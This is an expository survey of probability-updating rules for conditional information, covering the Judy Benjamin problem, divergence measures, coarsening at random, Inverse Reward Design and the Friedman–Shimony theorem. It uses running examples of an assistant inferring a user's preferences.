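Even the value of 2/3 is open to dispute. Bovens (2010) argued in *Judy Benjamin is a Sleeping Beauty* that the limiting case should have the same solution as the Sleeping Beauty puzzle, with Red at 1/3. He withdrew the argument in *Monty Hall drives a wedge between Judy Benjamin and the Sleeping Beauty*, a reply written with J. L. Ferreira, because it didn't account for which other messages Judy might have received. Grove and Halpern treat the message itself as an event and get 1/2 for the original problem.

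### Other measures of distance

Van Fraassen, Hughes and Harman (1986) returned to the case in *A Problem for Relative Information Minimizers, Continued*. By then van Fraassen no longer thought that the probability of Blue had to stay at 1/2. As Eva and colleagues recount the argument, lowering the probability of Red seems natural when the odds are 1:0, and nothing special about 1:0 would make lowering it irrational at 3:1.

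But the three found a second problem, which they considered more serious. They described two other measures of distance that agree with Jeffrey's rule and seem just as cautious as relative entropy. Each gives Judy a different credence in Blue, and the three saw no principled way to choose among the measures.

Eva and colleagues extend this to the whole family of f-divergences. Three members besides relative entropy show how far the answers spread. The Hellinger distance is Σ(√q_i − √p_i)², and the chi-squared divergence is Σ(q_i − p_i)²/p_i. The third is reversed relative entropy, the swapped version Σ p_i log(p_i/q_i). Their formulas give the following credences in Blue for different odds of Headquarters to Second Company within Red:

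| Measure that Judy minimises | 3:1 | 7:1 | 99:1 | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared divergence | 0.556 | 0.610 | 0.662 | 0.667 |
| Relative entropy | 0.533 | 0.578 | 0.654 | 0.667 |
| Hellinger distance | 0.517 | 0.546 | 0.625 | 0.667 |
| Reversed relative entropy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.667 |

The first three approach 2/3 smoothly, so Williams's continuity argument does not favour relative entropy over the other two. Some more complicated f-divergences even raise the probability of Red. A preference for small changes therefore does not determine how far or in which direction the probability of Blue should move.

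Reversed relative entropy keeps Blue at 1/2 because it weights each change by the old credences. If Judy's new credence in Red is r, her new credences in the two Red quadrants are 0.75r and 0.25r, and each Blue quadrant gets (1 − r)/2. The part of the measure that depends on her choice is

−0.25 log(0.75r) − 0.25 log(0.25r) − 0.5 log((1 − r)/2)

Expanding the logarithms leaves −0.5 log r − 0.5 log(1 − r) plus a constant, which is smallest at r = 0.5. The new odds within Red affect only the constant. In the usual direction of relative entropy, the change within Red is weighted by Judy's new credence in Red, so she can reduce the total by lowering that credence. Here the change is weighted by her old credence in Red, so moving credence to Blue doesn't reduce it. The same calculation shows that Red keeps its prior probability whatever that is, so if it starts at 0.3, it stays at 0.3.

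The last column of the table needs a special rule in this case. Reversed relative entropy is infinite for any distribution that gives zero probability to a quadrant Judy had considered possible. Certainty requires such a zero, so minimising reversed relative entropy cannot select a distribution. Eva and colleagues instead treat certainty as conditioning on an event, which gives 2/3. The result therefore jumps at certainty, and Williams's argument was meant to rule out such a jump.

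### Keeping Red fixed

Douven and Romeijn (2009) argue in *A new resolution of the Judy Benjamin problem* that Jeffrey's rule can solve the problem after all. They build on Richard Bradley's rule, known as Adams conditioning. It multiplies the credence in each possibility where the antecedent holds by the ratio of its new conditional probability to its old one, and leaves the other credences unchanged. Red Headquarters goes from 0.25 to 0.25 × (0.75/0.5) = 0.375, Red Second Company goes from 0.25 to 0.25 × (0.25/0.5) = 0.125, and Blue does not change.

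Jeffrey conditioning gives the same result if Judy assigns 0.375, 0.125 and 0.5 to the three members of her partition. Minimising reversed relative entropy also gives this result. The dispute is about whether Blue should get 0.5. Judy can apply Jeffrey's rule once she has that value, but the rule gives her no reason to accept it.

Such a reason might come from the kind of information she received. Dietrich, List and Bradley (2014), in *A Unified Characterization of Belief-Revision Rules*, treat Bayesian, Jeffrey and Adams revision within one framework, as responses to learning an event, new probabilities of events and new conditional probabilities, respectively. On this view, Judy uses Adams conditioning because she learned a conditional probability. Douven and Romeijn believe Adams conditioning suits most conditionals but not all, and that the right rule sometimes depends on which beliefs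 a person holds most firmly.

*Learning 'If'* (McNamara, 2024) gives another reason, based on a theory of what conditionals mean. It replaces the four quadrants with the 24 possible orderings of them. The first quadrant in an ordering is where Judy is. "If you are in Red, you are in Headquarters" is true when Red Headquarters comes before Red Second Company. McNamara sets the probability of each ordering as if Judy were drawing the quadrants from an urn without putting them back, so all 24 are equally likely.

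The conditional is true in 12 of the orderings. Six of these start with Red Headquarters and three with each of the Blue quadrants, so half of them put her in Red. Half of the 12 orderings in which the conditional is false also put her in Red. Judy can use ordinary Jeffrey conditioning to raise her credence in the conditional from 1/2 to 3/4. This gives 0.375, 0.125, 0.25 and 0.25, the same as Adams conditioning. McNamara proves that the two rules always agree in this way.

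McNamara's theory also answers Williams. If Judy becomes certain of the conditional, the probability of Red Second Company drops to zero but the probability of Blue stays at 1/2, so there is no jump. He gives up the assumption that being certain of the conditional is the same as ruling out a quadrant.

This answer depends heavily on the urn rule, though. The rule makes the conditional independent of whether Judy is in Red, and that independence keeps Red at 1/2. Someone who thought the officer was more likely to be right about Headquarters if Judy was in Red would assign different probabilities to the orderings and get a different answer.

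Another worry is that a person whose credences about conditionals do not follow ordinary conditioning could be led into a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. McNamara and Zhang argue in *Dutch Books, Indicative Conditionals, and Rational Updating* that the intuitive credences may be safe from this.

### The case for letting Blue rise

Defenders of maximum entropy object that their critics assume the odds within Red are independent of Judy's being in Red, which the officer never said and the problem does not support. This is a fair objection to the claim that the probability of Blue obviously has to stay the same. But the fact that the officer did not state independence does not show that the probability should rise, let alone by 0.033.

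Vasudevan (2020), in *Entropy and Insufficient Reason*, tries to make sense of the rise. McCutcheon (2019), in *Vasudevan on Judy Benjamin*, describes his defence as a form of "epistemic charity", in which Judy assumes that the officer's report leaves out no relevant information. McCutcheon then compares Vasudevan's motivating example with a new one that favours reversed relative entropy.

The assumption that the speaker has shared everything relevant could support either answer in Judy's case. An officer who left out nothing relevant would have mentioned any evidence that she was in Blue, and this officer claims not to know whether she is. The assumption is also risky for an assistant, because a person who explains what price-minded shoppers tend to accept has usually not tried to tell it everything relevant about the particular shopper it is dealing with.

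### Accuracy

Eva and colleagues look for a reason to prefer one measure that does not depend on intuitions about Judy. They suggest that she should adopt the credences she expects to be most accurate, among those that satisfy the constraint. One way to score inaccuracy is the logarithmic rule, under which Judy's penalty is −log of the credence she gave to the quadrant she is really in. Using her old credences to work out the expected penalty gives

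−Σ p_i log q_i

This differs from reversed relative entropy only by a constant, so minimising one minimises the other. The expected penalty is 1.458 for keeping Blue at 1/2 and 1.460 for the minimum relative entropy answer.

Other scoring rules give other answers. The Brier score, which uses squared errors, puts Blue at 0.556. Eva and colleagues reject it here because it leads to an updating rule that conflicts with Jeffrey's. In an example they cite from Ben Levinstein, a person is confident that the car behind a door is red and that ghosts do not exist. She glimpses the car and becomes fairly sure that it is not red. The squared-error rule then moves her credence in ghosts from near zero to near 1/2. Reversed relative entropy is the only measure that both agrees with Jeffrey's rule and comes from a strictly proper score. A score is strictly proper if any set of credences has a better expected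 score than every alternative, when the expectation is calculated from those credences.

A proof version of Eva, Hartmann and Rad's paper tried to justify ordinary minimum relative entropy, until McCutcheon found problems with the argument, which he describes in *Eva, Hartmann and Rad on Kullback-Leibler Minimization* (2019). The published version supports the reversed measure instead.

The corrected argument still has a weak point because it requires Judy to judge her new credences by her old ones, which the officer has just told her are wrong about Red. Ignoring the message would be the best choice by her old credences, with an expected penalty of 1.386. It is not obvious why she should use those credences to choose a revision when she no longer trusts them about the odds.

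### When the "if" part should change

Eva and colleagues allow that learning a conditional should sometimes change the probability of its antecedent. They imagine a scientist, Lena, whose theories all seem to imply that a certain experimental result is unlikely. An assistant tells her that someone miscalculated and that one of the theories makes the result very likely. If Lena already expects the result, the news should raise her confidence in that theory. If she expects the result not to occur, it should lower her confidence. If she has no view, her confidence should stay the same.

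The proposed strategy adds a constraint before the update. The credence in the antecedent must rise if the credence in the consequent (the "then" part) is above 1/2, fall if it is below 1/2, and stay the same if it is exactly 1/2. The learner then minimises reversed relative entropy. Judy's credence in Headquarters is 1/2, so her credence in Red does not change.

In *Bayesians Still Don't Learn from Conditionals*, Günther and Trpin (2022) charge that the strategy was reverse engineered from the examples meant to support it, and they give examples where it fails. In one, Bob expects his friend Laura to do a rain dance tomorrow, then hears that she will do one if it is sunny. Because he already expected the dance, the strategy makes him more confident that it will be sunny, which is absurd. In another, they change Judy's prior so that she gives the area named in the message 0.6 instead of 0.5.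 The strategy now raises her credence in Red, although the officer has told her no more about Red than before.

In another of their examples, Harry sees his friend Sue buying a ski outfit and then hears that if she passed her exam, her father will take her skiing. Harry should become more confident that she passed. If he is certain of the conditional, conditioning on it and on the outfit gives that result. But if he accepts it with probability 0.99, the strategy applies, and it makes him less confident that she passed because he had thought a ski trip unlikely. Günther and Trpin repair the strategy so that Harry can take the outfit into account first, but find that it still fails for conditionals like the one about the rain dance. They conclude that it may be time to look for tools outside the Bayesian framework.

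The strategy also has a mathematical problem. It requires the antecedent's probability to rise or fall by an unspecified amount, but reversed relative entropy is smallest when that probability stays the same. For any increase Lena considers, a smaller one gives a lower value, so the minimisation has no solution in two of her three cases.

Lena's three responses follow from ordinary conditioning if the learner treats the message as a correction to a likelihood and reconsiders what it has already seen. They don't require a threshold or a tool from outside the Bayesian framework. Suppose the delivery assistant assigns credence 1/2 each to "price" and "speed", and thinks either kind of user would accept a late parcel half the time. It then sees this user accept one. Its credences stay the same, because the observation was equally likely either way.

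Later the assistant learns that price-minded users accept late parcels three times in four. Her earlier acceptance now favours "price" by 0.75 to 0.5, so the credence in "price" rises to 0.6. If she had refused, the ratio would have been 0.25 to 0.5, and the credence would have fallen to 0.333. If the assistant had never seen her face the choice, the credence would have stayed at 0.5.

The same method works for the other examples. Harry has seen the ski outfit, and the conditional makes the outfit better evidence that Sue passed. Bob expects the rain dance because Laura dances regularly, so he has no observation about tomorrow's weather to reconsider, and his credence in sunshine does not change.

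Like Adams conditioning, this approach assumes that the message corrects what the assistant believes about price-minded users without revealing how common they are or whether this user is one. It also requires the assistant to keep a record of what it saw. In all three parcel cases, its credence in "price" was 1/2 before the correction, so it could not determine from that number alone whether to raise the credence, lower it or leave it unchanged.

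## Treating the message itself as evidence

To reinterpret the accepted parcel, the delivery assistant had to assume that the news about price-minded users did not depend on whether this user was one of them. Bayesians can make such assumptions explicit by enlarging the set of possibilities to include receiving the message as an event, then conditioning on that event. The original set, which lists only the ways the world might be, is called the naive space. The larger set, called the sophisticated space, also records which message someone would send in each case.

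### What the officer believes

*Probability Update* (Grove and Halpern 2013, first presented in 1997) applies this method to the Judy Benjamin problem. Van Fraassen treats the officer's message as a constraint that Judy's beliefs must satisfy, while Grove and Halpern treat it as a report of what the officer believes. Judy's own odds are even when she hears "3:1", so the message doesn't describe her beliefs, but it can describe the officer's.

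The officer's beliefs consist of four probabilities, one for each quadrant, that add up to 1. Judy does not know them, so Grove and Halpern give her a uniform distribution over all the possible combinations. Let s be the officer's probability that she is in the Headquarters area if she is in Red, and let b be the officer's probability that she is in Blue. Integrating over the combinations gives

P(s < q) = q

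P(b < p) = 3p² − 2p³

P(s < q and b < p) = q(3p² − 2p³)

The last expression is the product of the other two, so s and b are independent. Learning s tells Judy nothing about b.

Grove and Halpern assume the officer rounded, because the event "s is exactly 3/4" has probability zero. Judy therefore conditions on s lying within some tiny distance ε of 3/4. This leaves her distribution for b unchanged, with a mean of 1/2. Judy also trusts the officer, meaning that her own credence is the average of the credences the officer might have, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Her credence in Blue therefore stays at 1/2. The same argument works for any other odds, and for 3:1 all her credences are the same as under Adams conditioning.

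Grove and Halpern list five assumptions behind this result:

1. The officer's beliefs are a probability distribution over the four quadrants.
2. Judy's distribution over those beliefs is uniform when she describes them by the probabilities of three of the quadrants.
3. The officer could only send messages that give the odds within Red, and sent the true one.
4. The stated odds are accurate to within ε.
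5. Judy's credences are the average of the officer's possible credences.

The uniform distribution is the most doubtful of these, because there is more than one way to be uniform over a continuous range. Grove and Halpern mention two alternatives. Judy's prior could be uniform over the squares of three of the probabilities, but then she would start with a credence of 3/7 in Blue, which contradicts the story. Or it could be uniform over the officer's probability for Red and the splits within Red and within Blue, which gives her the right starting credences but makes extreme opinions about Blue much more likely. In both cases s and b are still independent, so the message doesn't change her credence in Blue.

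The answer changes if that independence fails. Suppose Judy knows that a patrol has searched one of the two Red areas, chosen by a coin toss, and had a two-thirds chance of finding her if she was there. She does not know which area it searched or what it found:

| What happened | Probability | Officer's odds within Red | Officer's credence in Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patrol searched Second Company and did not find her | 5/12 | 3:1 | 0.6 |
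| The patrol searched Headquarters and did not find her | 5/12 | 1:3 | 0.6 |
| The patrol found her | 1/6 | Certainty | 0 |

Judy's credence in Blue starts at 1/2, the average of the last column. If she hears "3:1", it rises to 0.6, and only the uniform distribution has changed. She could have foreseen the rise under minimum relative entropy, but not this one, because there was a one in six chance that her credence would fall to zero.

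### Objections to the uniform distribution

In *Regression to the Mean and Judy Benjamin*, McCutcheon argues that the uniform distribution is extremely unrealistic. It makes the officer's credence in Blue over 390 times as likely to lie between 0.267 and 0.268 as between 0 and 0.001, although an officer with good evidence that Judy is in Red would have a credence near zero. It also doesn't extend in any obvious way to a Judy who starts with a credence of 2/5 in Blue, and it can't be adjusted for how much the officer is likely to know.

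The Dirichlet distributions, a more flexible family, deal with all three complaints. They can have any average and can favour extreme or mild opinions. They all keep s and b independent, so Blue still stays at its starting value. The patrol is a more serious problem for Grove and Halpern, because it is an ordinary way for an officer to form an opinion and no Dirichlet distribution describes it.

McCutcheon also considers the case where the officer has ruled out only Red Second Company. The officer could report this as "if you are in Red, you are certainly in Headquarters" or as "if you are not in Red Headquarters, you are certainly in Blue". If Judy always keeps her credence in the "if" part fixed, her credence in Blue will be 1/2 after the first report and 3/4 after the second, even though the officer has the same evidence in both cases.

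Grove and Halpern avoid the contradiction because their officer has zero probability of ruling out any quadrant completely. "Certainly" then means "to within ε", and the two wordings describe different sets of opinions. A third wording, "the probability of Red Second Company is below ε", gives 2/3. It favours Blue because an officer who already thinks Red unlikely will give every part of it a low probability. The answer is consistent, but it depends on which quantity the officer rounded. McCutcheon concludes that Judy's credence in the limiting case should lie somewhere between 1/2 and 2/3, and that an exact value is unlikely to emerge.

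### The three prisoners

The choice of message can matter even when the message is an ordinary event. Two of three prisoners, a, b and c, will die, and each is equally likely to be spared. Prisoner a asks the jailer to name one of the other two who will die, and the jailer says "b". If a conditions on the fact that b will die, his chance of survival rises from 1/3 to 1/2. But hearing "c" would have had the same effect, so by this reasoning a could have raised his chance to 1/2 without asking.

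Grünwald and Halpern resolve the puzzle with a sophisticated space that contains four cases. If the jailer will spare b, he has to say "c", and if he will spare c, he has to say "b". If he will spare a, he can say either. The story leaves out how he chooses, and a's chance of survival depends on it:

| Probability that the jailer says "b" when he could say either | a's chance after "b" | a's chance after "c" |
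|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

No row has 1/2 in both columns, so conditioning in the naive space is wrong for at least one of the jailer's answers, whatever his habits are.

The same problem affects the assistant that is learning how long its answers should be. When the user said she did not want a short answer, the assistant ruled out "short" and gave "medium" and "long" a credence of 1/2 each. That would be correct if the assistant had asked her whether she wanted a short answer. But suppose the app has two buttons, "not short" and "not long", and a user who wants medium answers presses either with equal probability. Users who want long answers always press "not short", while only half of those who want medium answers do. The correct credences after "not short" are then 1/3 for medium and 2/3 for long.

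### Coarsening at random

The statisticians Heitjan and Rubin identified coarsening at random as the condition under which the naive space is good enough. A message is coarsened at random if it is equally likely in every world compatible with it. Conditioning on the message's content gives the same result as conditioning on its arrival if and only if this condition holds.

Grünwald and Halpern show that the condition is guaranteed only if no two possible messages can be true together. "Short" and "not short" meet this requirement, and so do the two possible answers when an assistant asks a user to choose between deliveries A and B. If there are two possible messages and they overlap, as with the two buttons, the condition can hold only if the probability that both are true is 0 or 1.

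For longer lists of messages, they reduce the question to a set of equations. Under coarsening at random, each message has a single probability γ of being sent, the same in every world where it is true. In each world, the probabilities of the true messages must add up to 1. With the two buttons this requires

short: γ(not long) = 1

medium: γ(not long) + γ(not short) = 1

long: γ(not short) = 1

These equations have no solution. If the app adds a "not medium" button, each user has two true buttons to choose from, and the equations become

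short: γ(not long) + γ(not medium) = 1

medium: γ(not long) + γ(not short) = 1

long: γ(not short) + γ(not medium) = 1

The only solution sets every γ to 1/2. Naive conditioning is now correct, provided every user is equally likely to press either of her two true buttons. Grünwald and Halpern prove that if such equations have a solution without negative numbers, coarsening at random is possible whatever the prior probabilities of the worlds. If there is no such solution, it is possible only if some worlds have probability zero.

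They also describe a procedure that produces every case of coarsening at random and no others. It picks a sensor independently of the world, reads it, and either reports the reading or discards it and starts again. The overall chance of discarding must be the same in every world. For the three buttons, the procedure would pick one of the lengths at random, check whether the user wants it, and report the answer only if it is "no". People who volunteer information rarely do this, because what they want affects what they choose to mention.

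An assistant also can't test for coarsening at random by studying its logs, because Gill, van der Laan and Robins proved that any pattern of messages is compatible with it. For example, half of all users might press "not short" and the other half "not long". Coarsening at random could still hold if nobody wants medium answers.

When a message changes the probabilities of several events, Jeffrey conditioning has a stricter requirement, that the message be equally likely in all the worlds within each event. After the garbled voice message, the assistant was 0.9 confident that the user did not want short answers, and it split that probability evenly between medium and long. This is correct only if users who want medium answers and users who want long ones are equally likely to leave such a message. If those who want long answers are twice as likely to leave it, the split should be 0.3 for medium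 and 0.6 for long. Grünwald and Halpern show that the requirement can be met when all the possible messages concern the same partition. There are proofs that, outside special cases, no sophisticated space gives the same answers as minimum relative entropy.

### What the larger space costs

Conditioning in the sophisticated space is always correct if the space and its probabilities are right, but an assistant may be unable to build that space. A user with 100 yes-or-no traits could be any of 2^100 (about 10^30) possible people, even before the assistant accounts for the messages she might send. The assistant could store what she has told it instead of listing the people who fit, but checking which people fit a long record can also be infeasible.

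Often nobody knows the probabilities either, as with the jailer's habits. Judy almost certainly had no list of possible radio messages in mind before she called, and she could not have known what kind of list she needed until the officer replied. If she makes up the list after hearing the message, she could choose probabilities that support what she wants to believe. Grove and Halpern accept that the method may give no definite answer. They suggest that in such cases Judy may not understand the information well enough to update on it.

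One response is to keep every answer that the unknown protocol allows. *Updating beliefs with incomplete observations* takes this approach to the Monty Hall puzzle, in which a game show host opens one of the doors that hide no prize. If the contestant knows nothing about how the host chooses between doors, neither sticking nor switching is better under every habit the host might have. For the assistant with two buttons, the credence in "medium" after "not short" could be anything from 0 to 1/2.

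van Ommen, Koolen and colleagues (2015), in *Robust Probability Updating*, choose a single answer by preparing for the worst case. They imagine that the sender picks messages to make the listener's predictions as bad as possible, and they find the prediction that limits the damage. For a fair die and the possible messages "1, 2, 3 or 4" and "3, 4, 5 or 6", naive conditioning on the first message gives each remaining number 1/4. The worst-case answer under the logarithmic penalty is 1/3 each for 1 and 2, and 1/6 each for 3 and 4, because the sender could also have reported a 3 or a 4 with the other message. For the two buttons it gives 1/3 for medium and 2/3 for long, as if users who want medium answers pressed at random.

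This approach needs no knowledge of the user's habits, but it still needs a complete list of the messages she could have sent. In some problems the answer also depends on how the listener measures errors. Grünwald and Halpern consider the simpler option of ignoring the message, and report that this often does better than updating in the naive space.

### A stated reward as evidence

Developers often tell an AI system what to want by writing a reward function. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that the system should treat the function as evidence about what the designer thinks, just as Grove and Halpern treat the officer's message as evidence about what the officer thinks. The designer wrote the function with certain environments in mind, and it is a guide to her wishes only in those environments.

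Suppose a developer gives the delivery assistant the reward 0.5 × speed + 0.5 × price. She tested it on deliveries to the user's door and never thought about parcels left with a neighbour, so her formula gives "left with a neighbour" a weight of 0. The true weight might be −1, 0 or 1, and the assistant starts with a probability of 1/3 for each. All three weights lead to the same choices among the deliveries she tested, so she was equally likely to write 0 whichever is true. Conditioning on her formula therefore leaves each probability at 1/3, whereas an assistant that takes the formula literally becomes certain that the weight is 0.

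Hadfield-Menell and colleagues express this with a Boltzmann model of the designer. If w is the list of true weights and w̃ the list she wrote down, then

P(w̃ | w) = exp(β w·φ̃)/Z(w)

Here φ̃ is the list of average features of the robot's behaviour when it follows w̃ in the training environment, and β measures how good the designer is at designing rewards. Z(w) adds up the same exponential for every reward function she could have written. It is the hardest part to compute, because the robot has to work out how it would have behaved under each alternative. The paper's approximation takes less computation. It treats her reward as if she had given β demonstrations of the behaviour it produces, and the robot learns from those.

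The robot also has to account for its uncertainty when it chooses. Suppose a new delivery scores 0.9 on both speed and price but leaves the parcel with a neighbour. Its reward is −0.1, 0.9 or 1.9, depending on the true weight, while delivery A, which goes to the door, has a reward of 0.55. The new delivery's average reward is 0.9, so an assistant that maximises expected reward chooses it, as the literal assistant would. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot judge options by the worst case among sampled reward functions, which here favours A.

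"Inverse Reward Design" tested whether a robot does better by treating its designer's reward as evidence of what the designer wants. The tests used Lavaland, a simulated grid where a robot has to reach a target and should prefer dirt to grass. The training maps had no lava, but 5% of the squares in the test maps did. In the harder version, the robot had no lava detector, only 50 numbers describing each square, and the designer's reward covered only targets, dirt and grass. Robots that treated the reward as evidence crossed lava less often than those that took it literally. The method also helped when two sensors agreed during training but disagreed in the test. Both kinds of robot did worse when the designer defined the reward on the output of a terrain classifier. Robots that took the reward literally did worse because the classifier could mistake lava for a target. Those that treated it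 as evidence had to infer the reward from behaviour planned on the classifier's labels, which are not a linear function of the 50 numbers.

The experiments involved no human designers, and the model assumes that a designer's errors are not systematic. The robot also needs information about which environments she considered. A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid good things, such as a pot of gold, along with dangers such as lava. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) tries to reduce the robot's uncertainty instead. Its system proposes new environments to the designer and treats each reward she writes for them as further evidence.

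### Examples that a teacher chooses

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their method to how people understand "some of the apples are red". Listeners usually infer that not all are red, because the speaker would otherwise have said "all". The same inference applies when a user volunteers comparisons instead of answering the assistant's questions.

Suppose the assistant's credence is uniform over w, the weight the user puts on speed, from 0 to 1. The user knows w and can show the assistant a pair of deliveries that reveals whether w is above or below one of the thresholds 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. She picks the pair that rules out the largest range of w. If she shows that w is above 0.7, an assistant that conditions naively will spread its credence evenly from 0.7 to 1, with a mean of 0.85. But if w were above 0.8, she would have chosen a more informative pair. An assistant that knows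 how she chooses therefore concludes that w is between 0.7 and 0.8, with a mean of 0.75.

*ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (Mirenzi and Admoni, 2027) tests teaching of this kind. Its learner treats each pair as a plain half-space and infers nothing from the teacher's choice of that pair over others. It does model what the teacher believes it knows. That belief goes out of date when somebody else teaches the learner in the meantime, so the learner shows the teacher a pair that corrects it, to keep her from repeating what the learner already knows.

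Even without the inference, letting the teacher choose helped. An answer to the learner's own question provides at most one bit of information on average, because the learner cannot know in advance which way it will go. A teacher who knows the answer can pick a pair that eliminates more than half of the remaining possibilities. Mirenzi and Admoni simulated four teachers who took turns of two rounds each, with between 10 and 30 reward features, and counted the rounds needed to reach an alignment of 0.8 (1 is a perfect match with the true reward):

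| Who chose the pairs | Rounds per feature |
|---|---|
| The learner | 1.6 |
| Teachers who did not know what the others had taught | 1.1 |
| Teachers who received the learner's corrections | 0.95 |
| Teachers who always knew what the learner believed | 0.8 |

They then asked 101 people to teach a simulated robot where to put a fork, a knife and a cup around a plate. In each 16-round block, participants alternated with a simulated co-teacher whose examples they could not see. Depending on the block, the robot gave them no information about its beliefs, a summary of them, or a correction aimed at the participant's likely misunderstanding. Corrections led to better final alignment than no information (by 0.30 standard deviations) or summaries (by 0.24). Participants' own teaching also improved the robot more with corrections than with no information, but not significantly more than with summaries.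 These effects are small and concern what the robot told people, not what it inferred from their choices.

In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) study a robot that does make the inference. A person and a robot take turns placing blocks, and the robot doesn't know which of two shapes the person wants. At one point, the next block for an L can go on top or at the side, while the other shape needs one at the side. Suppose the robot starts with a credence of 0.3 in the other shape. If it assumes that the person chooses at random between equally good moves, a block at the side raises that credence only to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5), or 0.46. The robot still builds the L, and the person can't stop it on that turn.

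If a person knows the robot is watching and wants the L, she would put the block on top to avoid confusion. A robot that expects this takes a block at the side as a clear sign that she wants the other shape. Other researchers worry that such a robot will make mistakes when the person isn't trying to teach it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that the robot will at least respond more to what people do.

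In this example, the benefit of expecting teaching is larger than the risk. If everyone teaches, the robot that expects teaching always builds the right shape, while the other robot does so 70% of the time. If nobody teaches, the robot that expects teaching is right 65% of the time, and the other is still right 70% of the time. The robot can also include both people who teach and people who don't in its sophisticated space and condition on the block. With these numbers, a block at the side should convince it that the other shape is more likely if it puts the chance that the person is teaching above one in seven.

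## The loaded die and the Friedman–Shimony theorem

Minimum relative entropy lets an assistant update on "the average length she wants is 2.5" without working out how likely that message was. In *Jaynes's Maximum Entropy Prescription and Probability Theory* (1971), Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony proved that, for averages, conditioning in a sophisticated space cannot lead to the same credences except in a trivial case, so minimum relative entropy is not generally a shortcut to an answer that conditioning supports.

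### What conditioning requires

A learner who conditions cannot expect its credence in anything to rise, or to fall. If it may receive various messages m, the laws of probability give

P(A) = Σ P(m) P(A | m)

The prior is the average of the possible posteriors, each weighted by the probability of the message that leads to it.

The converse also holds. Suppose a rule moves the learner to credences q_m after message m, and some message probabilities P(m) make these credences average to the prior. The learner can then assign probability P(m) × q_m(w) to each pair of a world w and a message m. These pairs form a sophisticated space, and conditioning on m in that space gives q_m. So a rule matches conditioning in some larger space if and only if such message probabilities exist.

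### The proof

Friedman and Shimony considered a physical system with n energy states. Maximum entropy gives each state a probability of 1/n when nothing else is known, and gives the exponential distribution when the expected energy is known. They proved that these two assignments are consistent only if the learner was certain all along that the expected energy would equal the plain average of the energy levels. Friedman (1973) points out in *Replies to Tribus and Motroni and to Gage and Hestenes* that, in physical terms, the learner must be certain that the system's surroundings are at infinite temperature.

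The three answer lengths are enough to show why. After a stated average, the credences in short, medium and long answers stand in the ratio 1/x : 1 : x, where x = exp(λ), so

q(medium) = 1/(x + 1 + 1/x)

For positive x, the sum x + 1/x is at least 2, and it equals 2 only when x = 1. The credence in "medium" is therefore at most 1/3, and it equals 1/3 only when the stated average is 2:

| Stated average | Short | Medium | Long |
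|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.616 | 0.268 | 0.116 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 2.2 | 0.238 | 0.323 | 0.438 |
| 2.5 | 0.116 | 0.268 | 0.616 |
| 2.8 | 0.026 | 0.147 | 0.826 |

Numbers that never exceed 1/3 can only average 1/3 if they all equal 1/3, so the assistant would have to be certain, before hearing the report, that the average would be 2. If it thinks reports of 1.5, 2 and 2.5 are equally likely, its credence in "medium" after the report will be 0.290 on average, down from 0.333 now. The assistant could therefore expect to lower its confidence that the user wants medium answers just by asking for an average.

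The assistant that considered five mixtures of lengths avoids this problem because it conditions. Its credence in "medium" is 1/3 after any of the three averages it might hear, while its credence in "short" is 0.583, 0.333 or 0.083, depending on which one it hears.

Friedman and Shimony's own proof needed one of the possible values to equal the average of them all, as 2 does here. That leaves out an ordinary die, since no face shows 3.5. Shimony (1973), in *Comment on the Interpretation of Inductive Probabilities*, removed the restriction. In the notation used here, minimum relative entropy multiplies the prior credence in possibility j by exp(λf_j)/Z. If the posteriors average back to the prior, this factor must average 1 for every j. Now replace f_j with a variable f and average over the values of λ that the learner thinks it might end up with:

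g(f) = E[exp(λf)/Z(λ)]

For any λ other than zero, exp(λf) curves upward as f increases, and so does an average of such curves. Such a curve can pass through a given height at most twice. But g must equal 1 at each of the possible values, and there are at least three of them. So λ must be zero with certainty, which means the learner was sure it would learn nothing new from the constraint.

Shimony wrote this argument for a uniform prior, but it works for any prior that gives every possibility some weight, so the assistant can't avoid the conflict by starting with a lower credence in "medium". There is no conflict when only two values are possible. If the values are 1 and 2, an average of 1.7 means that the probability of 2 is 0.7, and the update is a case of Jeffrey conditioning.

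For a die, faces 3 and 4 together correspond to "medium". If the average is 4.5, as in Jaynes's famous example, maximum entropy assigns faces 1 to 6 probabilities of 0.054, 0.079, 0.114, 0.165, 0.240 and 0.347. The combined credence in 3 and 4 drops from 0.333 to 0.280, and every other average except 3.5 also lowers it.

Neither of two other measures of distance handles both Judy's case and the averages. Reversed relative entropy keeps Blue at 1/2 for Judy, but it lowers the credence in "medium" after every average other than 2. At 2.5 the credence falls to 0.226, lower than with ordinary relative entropy. The chi-squared divergence leaves "medium" at 1/3 for averages between 1.33 and 2.67, and at 2.5 it gives the same credences as the five mixtures. But it fails for Judy, because it raises Blue whenever the officer gives odds other than 1:1.

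### Odds and overlapping events

Judy's case breaks the same requirement in the opposite direction. Under minimum relative entropy, her credence in "medium" can only fall and her credence in Blue can only rise. So unless she is certain the officer will say "1:1", her possible credences in Blue average more than 1/2.

Teddy Seidenfeld (1986) proved a general version as Result 4 of *Entropy and Uncertainty*. A learner starts with any prior, hears new odds for two events that cannot both be true, and updates by minimising relative entropy. As in Judy's case, the update multiplies the odds that one of the two is true by exp(−d), where d measures how much the split between them changes. The learner's credence that neither is true therefore rises unless the new odds equal the old ones.

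For example, suppose the assistant hears that a user is twice as likely to want a long answer as a medium one. Its credence in "short" rises from 0.333 to 0.346. If the user were ten times as likely to want the long answer, it would rise to 0.424.

Grünwald and Halpern look for the simplest kind of message that goes beyond Jeffrey conditioning, and they find the conflict there too. Their messages give the probabilities of two events that overlap and don't cover all the possibilities. An example is "She is price-minded with probability 0.8 and accepts late delivery with probability 0.7." They call such a message Jeffrey-like if updating on one of the probabilities already makes the other correct. They prove (Theorem 5.3) that if there are two possible messages of this kind and at least one is not Jeffrey-like, minimum relative entropy cannot agree with conditioning after both. A pair of probabilities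 picked at random from the continuous range has probability zero of being Jeffrey-like.

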